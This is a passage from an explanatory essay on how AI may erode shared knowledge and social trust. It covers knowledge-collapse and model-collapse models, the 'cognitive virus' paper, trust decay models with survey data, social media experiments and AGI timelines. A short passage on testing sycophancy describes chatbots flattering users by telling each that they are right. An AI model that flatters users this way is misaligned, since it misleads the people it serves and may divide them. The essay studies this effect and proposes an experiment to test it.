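- The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date.

The main equation gives the next period's stock of general knowledge:

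*X*(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(*X* + *λIe*)]

Here *X* is the present stock, measured by how precisely people can estimate the general facts they need. *e* is the effort each person puts into learning, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods.

For example, suppose Σ² is 0.1 and *X* is 5. If people's learning adds 5, the stock rises to 10, and change in the world then brings it back to 5, so it is stable. If AI reduces what people's learning adds to 2, the stock falls to 4.1 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.6.

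That is a decline but not a collapse, because effort stayed at its new level. In the full model, however, effort can keep falling. General knowledge makes learning more worthwhile, since a doctor who understands a disease can make better use of a patient's symptoms. As general knowledge shrinks, people have less reason to learn, so they learn less and that knowledge shrinks further. More accurate AI advice also reduces the reward for learning.

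Whether this ends in collapse depends on how much people cut their effort to learn when the reward for learning falls. Suppose general knowledge is already very low and then falls to a quarter of that. In the model, this halves the reward for learning. It also cuts the effort needed to maintain general knowledge to a sixteenth, because vague knowledge loses less than precise knowledge when the world changes. If people cut their effort to a quarter, they still learn more than enough and knowledge recovers, but if they cut it to a sixty-fourth, knowledge dwindles to nothing.

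In the model, if people would keep up more than a sixteenth of their learning when it became half as rewarding (an elasticity below 4), AI reduces general knowledge but can't destroy it. If they would keep up less than that, a society that starts with little knowledge can lose it all, and once AI is accurate enough, every society does. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that summaries of the model often leave out this condition for total loss. The condition is demanding, since few people would cut their learning that much. Doctors, for instance, have to complete years of training however good AI becomes.

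The other assumptions also make collapse easier. The model assumes identical generations that don't overlap, and Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that changing this would alter its main results. In real life, an older engineer who learned the trade before AI can teach younger ones for decades. AI can also add to general knowledge, as it has by helping scientists design new proteins. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include this, some general knowledge survives even if people stop learning.

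Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a drastic remedy in which governments would suspend AI agents until public knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit how accurate their advice could be. Making medical advice less accurate would harm patients now to prevent a loss that may never happen. Improving public forums and other ways of sharing knowledge would be safer, and it always helps in the research's model.

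This seems to conflict with Zhong and colleagues' finding that separate groups protect variety, but the models are about different kinds of sharing. One is about sharing solutions, which adds to what everyone knows, and the other is about sharing shortcuts, which can reduce how many people look for solutions. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on one source. In its model, replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people worse at learning about at least one subject.

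### AI that learns from AI

Models that train on the output of earlier models can lose accuracy and variety, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes how this turns the use of AI into a problem of cooperation. It considers pairs of people working together, each of whom can do their own share, leave it to AI, or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work themselves, but the AI's work gets worse as more people use it.

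In one of the paper's examples, doing the work yourself takes 2 units of effort and benefits you and your partner by 2.25 each. Using AI takes 1.5 units of effort. The first people to use it save half a unit and lose nothing, so others follow, and the AI's work gets worse. People stop switching once half of them use AI and its work benefits each partner by 1.75, because an AI user then loses as much from the worse work as they save in effort. Their partner also loses half a unit, without saving any effort in return. After subtracting effort, everyone ends up with an average benefit of 2.25, compared with 2.5 before AI existed.

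Baumann and colleagues prove that in their model this always happens when people would have done the task without AI and the deterioration is strong enough that some of them still do it themselves. For tasks nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings, AI makes people better off. The harm could spread if people who get used to AI for transcripts start using it for journalism too.

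They conclude that a lasting mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm, but that holds only if people are all alike, as they are in the model. A mixture would be harmless if some people went on writing because they enjoy it or do it better than AI, as they might. The assumption that AI gets worse with use is also doubtful so far. AI models have improved rapidly since 2022, even as AI text has spread across the internet. Developers can choose their training data, and any deterioration from AI text has been smaller than the gains from other improvements. A loss of variety might be harder to notice, though, because most tests of AI measure whether its answers are correct, not how much they differ.

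### The report of a "cognitive virus"

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), by Ricard Solé, Michael Levin and seven co-authors, proposes that the use of language models spreads from person to person like a virus, and explores the idea with a mathematical model. Tangermann (2026) covered the paper for Futurism in *Scientists Say LLMs Appear to Be Acting as a Cognitive Virus*, and wrote that language models are infecting people and "actively making us dumber".

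In the simplest epidemic models, as in the loop of harms described earlier, growth levels off unless each case causes at least one more. Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026), a glossary entry on the paper, describes a model in which people are non-users, regular users who could still stop, or dependent users who have lost the skill that AI replaced. In this model, past a threshold, a small increase in use can push a whole population into dependence that is hard to reverse. The paper also explores ways to prevent this, such as making it easier for people to stop.

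The paper's case for harm depends on the assumption that dependent users lose skills. It didn't measure whether anyone had become less intelligent, and the social spread of AI use isn't evidence of harm, since bicycles and good recipes spread that way too. The assumption is plausible, much as drivers who always follow satellite navigation may get worse at finding their own way. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes whether people who practise less because of AI lose skills permanently as an open question. Dependence on AI also wouldn't by itself make beliefs uniform if each person's chatbot agreed with them.

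### What people are doing outside the models

Cultural collapse, knowledge collapse and runaway dependence have so far occurred only in models, and most of the evidence on flattery, denial and open persuasion comes from short experiments. But researchers have measured some changes in ordinary life.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help. People also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good replacement. These findings fit the theory that AI reduces contributions to common knowledge, but they don't show that knowledge itself has shrunk. Many questions on such sites repeat old ones, and little is lost if a chatbot answers those. A better test would be whether programmers still publish solutions to problems too new for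 any AI to have learned about.

Baumann and colleagues cite studies that found AI-generated text in Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers. They also cite evidence that language models have begun to influence how people speak. This suggests that writing and speech could become more uniform, but beliefs might not, because two newspapers can use the same chatbot to argue for opposite policies.

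People also seem to ask chatbots about politics fairly rarely. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in nearly 6%. Such infrequent use limits how quickly chatbots could divide or unite political opinion.

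These studies measured what people write and where they look for answers, not whether their beliefs have moved together or apart. Both could happen at once. People who ask a neutral question, such as how to treat a burn, will probably get much the same answer from any chatbot and come to agree. People who reveal their opinion as they ask may each be told that they are right. Researchers could test this by giving one group a chatbot that flatters and another group one that doesn't, then asking both the same factual questions every few months. If flattery divides people, answers in the first group should drift further apart than in the second, mostly on subjects where participants had already taken a side.

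## Do the effects build up, and could they become severe before AGI?

So far, researchers have measured mostly small effects of AI on trust and cooperation, many of them in experiments that lasted minutes or weeks. A small effect could still do serious damage if people lose a little trust every year and never regain it. If they regain it almost as fast as they lose it, they will end up only slightly less trusting than before.

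### Losing trust and regaining it

A simple model shows how much depends on recovery. Let *T* be the share of people who trust strangers, from 0 to 1. Each year, a share *e* of those who trust strangers stop doing so, perhaps because a fake message fooled them. A share *r* of everyone else starts trusting, perhaps because strangers treated them well. The next year's level is then

*T*(next) = *T* − *eT* + *r*(1 − *T*)

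Trust stops changing when gains equal losses. This happens when the share of people who trust is *r*/(*r* + *e*), where *r* is the rate at which people without trust regain it and *e* is the rate at which people with trust lose it. If *r* is 0.10 and *e* is 0.02, trust settles at 0.83. If AI raises *e* to 0.05, it settles at 0.67. That is a serious loss, but trust doesn't collapse, because as it falls, fewer people are left to lose it and more can regain it.

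But people may need some trust to rebuild trust. Someone who avoids strangers rarely finds out that most of them are honest, and people who distrust one another may not agree to pay for the courts that would make cheating risky. To model this, suppose the yearly gain is *ρT*(1 − *T*), where *ρ* is the strength of repair. Trust then settles at 1 − *e*/*ρ*. With *ρ* at 0.10, the same rise in *e* lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.50, and if *e* reaches 0.10, trust eventually falls to zero.

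| How trust recovers | New yearly loss (*e*) | Trust at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without needing trust | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Without needing trust | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Only through trust | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Only through trust | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0 |

When *e* rises to 0.05, trust falls by about 0.1 in the first five years in both versions, so we couldn't tell from a few years of survey data which kind of society we live in. Even in the worst case, trust takes more than 80 years to fall below 0.1.

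The two versions differ more in how fast trust returns. Suppose *e* stays at 0.10 for ten years and then drops back to 0.02, because of new laws, public resistance or better ways to check messages. Trust comes within 0.05 of its old level after about 14 years in the first version and more than 30 in the second. Since trust recovers in both, the model gives no reason to expect a permanent collapse without a further assumption, such as that repair stops once trust falls below some level.

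Real societies probably lie between the two versions. Marquette Law School Poll's *Adults born before 1960 are the most trustful of other people* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans who trust most people start a conversation with a stranger at least once a month, compared with 52% of those who don't. If such conversations help rebuild trust, then trust is easier to rebuild where more of it remains, but distrustful people still have many of these conversations.

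There is also some direct evidence of recovery. *Americans’ Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 Americans the same question in March 2020 and February 2025. Between the two dates, 14% gained trust in most people and 11% lost it. If a third trusted most people at the start, about 32% of that group lost their trust and 21% of the others gained it. If those rates continued, the share who trust most people would settle at about 40%, slightly higher than where it began. Some people may have been unsure and answered differently the second time, but the survey gives no sign that Americans had become unable to regain trust.

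### Where trust has fallen and where it has risen

Trust fell in the United States long before chatbots existed. In the long-running General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted dropped from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Silver and colleagues found the same 34% in 2023–24.

One proposed explanation for part of the long decline in trust is that each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before it, so average trust falls as older people die. In Marquette Law School's 2026 polls, 77% of those born before 1960 trusted most people, compared with 35% of those born in the 2000s.

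Trends differ in other countries. *Social Trust, Political Ideology and Democratic Satisfaction in Europe* (López-Ruiz, 2025) uses the European Social Survey to compare three groups of countries over two decades. *Steady, but not recovering* (Biddle and Gray, 2026) reports on a series of Australian polls that began in 2019.

| Place | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| United States, share who trust most people (Marquette Law School Poll) | 55% (2021) | 54% (2026) |
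| Australia, average from 0 to 10 (Biddle and Gray) | 5.53 (October 2019) | 5.32 (June 2026) |
| Ten mostly northern and western European countries, average from 0 to 10 (López-Ruiz) | 5.28 (2002–2010) | 5.53 (2023–24) |
| Southern Europe, same scale | 4.61 (2002–2010) | 4.69 (2023–24) |
| Five newer EU members in central and eastern Europe, same scale | 4.15 (2002–2010) | 4.71 (2023–24) |

The Marquette figures are higher than those of Silver and colleagues, probably because the questions differ. Marquette asks whether most people can or can't be trusted, while the usual question offers the milder alternative "you can't be too careful". Not every European country took part in every round, so some of the changes in Europe may come from a different mix of countries.

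Switzerland had also avoided a general decline in trust by 2024, although trust there peaked in 2017–2018 and young people had gained less than old people, according to LIVES's *Social trust in Switzerland* (2026). In Ireland, by contrast, trust in most people fell between 2023 and 2025, according to official figures reported in Meath Chronicle's *Level of trust in most people down, figures show* (2026).

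Australia has the clearest recent fall in trust. In June 2026, Biddle and Gray's polls recorded their lowest figure this decade. SBS reports a larger fall in another survey, in which half of Australians felt that most people can be trusted, down from 61% in 2020. But Biddle and Gray found that trust had risen during the pandemic, so 2020 is an unusually high starting point.

People may also believe that trust is falling faster than it is. In the June 2026 Marquette poll, 82% of Americans thought Americans' trust in one another was shrinking and 5% thought it was growing, although the poll's own measure of trust had barely changed in five years. This belief could itself reduce cooperation. Players in the public goods game tend to give less when they expect others to give less, so people who wrongly think everyone has become distrustful may stop cooperating with strangers who would have cooperated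 with them.

### Can anyone see AI in the figures?

These surveys don't show that AI has lowered trust. AI chatbots became widely available at about the same time in most rich countries, but trust has since fallen in Australia and Ireland and barely changed in the United States. Countries could react differently to the same technology, so AI may still have had an effect.

A few years of data can also be misleading. Suppose 55% of people trust others, *r* is 0.10, and trust is stable until AI adds 0.03 to the yearly loss in 2022. The first version of the model then predicts 51% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. The Marquette poll found the same fall from 55% in 2022 to 51% in 2025, and someone writing that year could have presented it as evidence that AI was reducing trust. But trust rose to 54% in 2026, even though more people were using AI than ever.

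So AI probably hasn't had an effect that large in the United States, unless something else raised trust at the same time. If AI instead added only 0.005 to the yearly loss, trust would be about 1 percentage point lower after four years, a difference easily hidden by the ordinary ups and downs of polls.

Young people tend to use AI more than older people, but trust among Americans born in the 2000s rose from 23% in 2021 to 35% in 2026. This isn't evidence that AI increases trust, because these Americans were growing up during those five years, and the Swiss researchers found that trust rises with age, especially between 18 and 30.

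Trust in strangers' honesty can also change differently from trust in their judgement. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who trust the public's democratic judgement fell from 54% in 2024 to 51% in 2026. This decline could make people less willing to accept an election result without making them less willing to help a neighbour.

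Research on AI hasn't filled this gap. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies from 2010 to 2024. Among the 768 on well-being, the most common subject had recently become social cohesion, which included misinformation, surveillance, concentration of power, and the weakening of trust and community bonds. But 64% of the studies on social cohesion were conceptual, meaning they developed arguments without collecting data.

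About half (51%) of the review's studies on social cohesion expected AI's effects to be mainly negative. This is weak evidence about what AI has done, because these are expectations and many of the researchers may be relying on the same few arguments. The review lists empirical evidence and long-term effects on relationships as gaps in the research. Its search ended in 2024, so it missed most of the experiments on cooperation with AI, but those experiments were too short to show whether trust keeps falling.

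### What two decades of social media have shown

Social media is the closest precedent, because people have long blamed it for dividing societies and researchers have had years to test whether it does. Most of the experiments concern affective polarization, which means liking one's own political side and disliking the other. This is different from a general distrust of strangers, though hostility between parties may contribute to it.

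The largest test of leaving social media took place before the 2020 American election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to give up their accounts for six weeks, and the others $25 to do so for one week.

Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030. Neither effect was reliably different from zero once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Effects on political opinions and on whether people saw the election as legitimate were also close to zero. People who left Facebook knew less about current news and took part in politics less, mainly because they posted less and signed fewer petitions online.

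These effects are small, but the long-term rise in polarization is also slow. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the effect of leaving Facebook is real, five extra weeks away undid about a year and a half of that growth. We can't tell from the experiment whether the effect grows with more time away or stops there, and the difference matters a great deal.

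Changing what people see has produced a similar result. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to rearrange the posts that 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Language models picked out posts such as those that both Democrats and Republicans were likely to find valuable. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap had been growing by about 0.6 points a year.

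This experiment is encouraging because AI helped reduce hostility, and people even spent slightly more time on X. However, the intervention didn't reliably change empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online.

Results from the US may not hold elsewhere. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment during France's 2022 presidential election, in which leaving Facebook had no overall effect on political or social polarization. In Bosnia, *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* found that people who left Facebook came to view other ethnic groups less favorably. This effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed people's home areas were, possibly because some people meet members of other groups mainly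 online. *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a larger experiment planned since then in 23 countries, which will measure attitudes between groups after two weeks of reduced use.

Taking one person off social media won't undo any change it has made to a whole society, which is a weakness of all these experiments. Someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it, reads news written for it and votes for politicians who campaign on it. Experiments in which individuals give up AI have the same weakness, because someone who stops using chatbots will still receive letters that chatbots may have written. Such experiments can detect changes in loneliness, which in one trial remained lower two weeks later, but would largely miss the loss of evidence that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe.

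Surveys can also miss such effects, or suggest effects that don't exist. In the 2026 Marquette polls, 59% of Americans who used no more than one social media platform trusted most people, compared with 46% of those who used five or more. But the heavy users were also younger, and within each generation there was no consistent link between social media use and trust. A survey that found less trust among heavy AI users would have the same problem.

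A better test would compare whole towns or schools that adopt AI at different times. Even that might not give an answer before AGI exists. After about twenty years of social media, researchers still disagree about its effects on societies, and AGI may be less than twenty years away.

### How much time is there?

How long these effects have to build up before AGI depends partly on what AGI means. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. Their 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for all tasks at 2060, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

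The test scores from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a much earlier date. If scores kept rising as fast as they did from GPT-4 (27% in March 2023) to GPT-5 (57% in August 2025), an AI would reach 100% in early 2029. But the last abilities, such as storing new long-term memories, may be the hardest to achieve. Some people think AGI is already here, which would mean the period before AGI is over.

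If AGI is only a few years away, cultural change may be too slow to matter. In the United States, trust fell by 12 percentage points over 46 years, about a quarter of a point a year. At that rate, it would fall by less than 1 more point by early 2029. A decline that happens mainly because one generation replaces another can't go much faster.

But trust can also change within a generation. A quarter of the Americans in the panel that Silver and colleagues describe changed their answer within five years, and the Australian surveys suggest that national averages can move noticeably in a few years. So a faster fall is possible, though nobody has shown that AI is causing one.

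In the model's worst case, where *e* jumps to 0.10 and people regain trust only by trusting others, the level of trust falls from 0.80 to 0.68 in two years and to 0.30 in twenty. A severe loss of trust before AGI is therefore unlikely if AGI arrives by 2029, but possible if it takes decades and repair is weak. The longer timeline would also give people much more time to notice the damage and respond.

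### Would a small loss of trust make AGI more dangerous?

A modest loss of trust could matter even if AGI comes soon. Companies and governments may need to agree on safety rules before anyone builds AGI, and the public may need to accept the drawbacks of those rules. If distrust made such agreements less likely, it would raise the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, even if it had not done severe damage before then.

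The link is most plausible for the public. Silver and colleagues report that 78% of Americans who trust most people would save water or electricity if officials asked them to, compared with 64% of those who don't. People who trust others are also twice as likely to trust the federal government most of the time (22% versus 11%). A safety rule that made AI services slower or more expensive might get more support from people who expect others to accept it too.

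Yet these differences are modest. Even if distrust caused the whole 14-point gap, a fall in trust of 10 percentage points would lower the share willing to save water by only 1.4 points. These figures also rely on people's predictions of their own behavior. And trust was only modestly linked to attending community meetings or working with others on local problems, which are closer to the cooperation a safety campaign needs.

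Distrustful people also tend to be less satisfied with democracy. In the European data for 2023–24, people who scored 1 point higher on López-Ruiz's 10-point trust scale were about 0.3 to 0.5 points more satisfied with how democracy worked in their country. This may mean that trust supports democratic government, that good government makes people trusting, or that something else, such as a secure job, encourages both. Dissatisfied citizens may still support democracy as a system. In Australia, such support rose from 66.9% in May 2025 to 72.0% in June 2026, while trust in other people reached its lowest level of the decade.

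Agreements between companies or states depend much less on whether ordinary people trust strangers. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched medium-range missiles. They didn't trust each other, so they let inspectors visit each other's bases. Rival AI labs have a similar problem, and inspections could assure each lab that the other was slowing down. More trust among ordinary people wouldn't give the labs that assurance.

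AI could still damage this kind of agreement by making it easier to fake evidence, such as the records a lab shows to inspectors. A survey that asks whether most people can be trusted might not detect the resulting loss of trust in documents. AI could also help inspectors find cheating.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe from AGI is 10% without a safety agreement and 4% with one, and the chance of an agreement is 50%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 7%. If a 10-point fall in trust made an agreement 1.4 percentage points less likely, as in the example of saving water, the overall chance would rise to about 7.1%. That extra risk, roughly 1 in 1,200, is worth worrying about when so much is at stake, but it is small compared with the original 7%. Every number assumed here is invented except the 1.4, and even that one comes from a question about water and electricity.

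Some distrust could make AGI less dangerous. Voters who doubt what AI companies tell them may be more likely to demand inspections. Trust has been low in the United States for years, and in November 2026 Americans approved nearly all the measures to restrict data centres. Distrust does the most to prevent a safety agreement when people doubt the inspectors or the others who would have to follow the rules.
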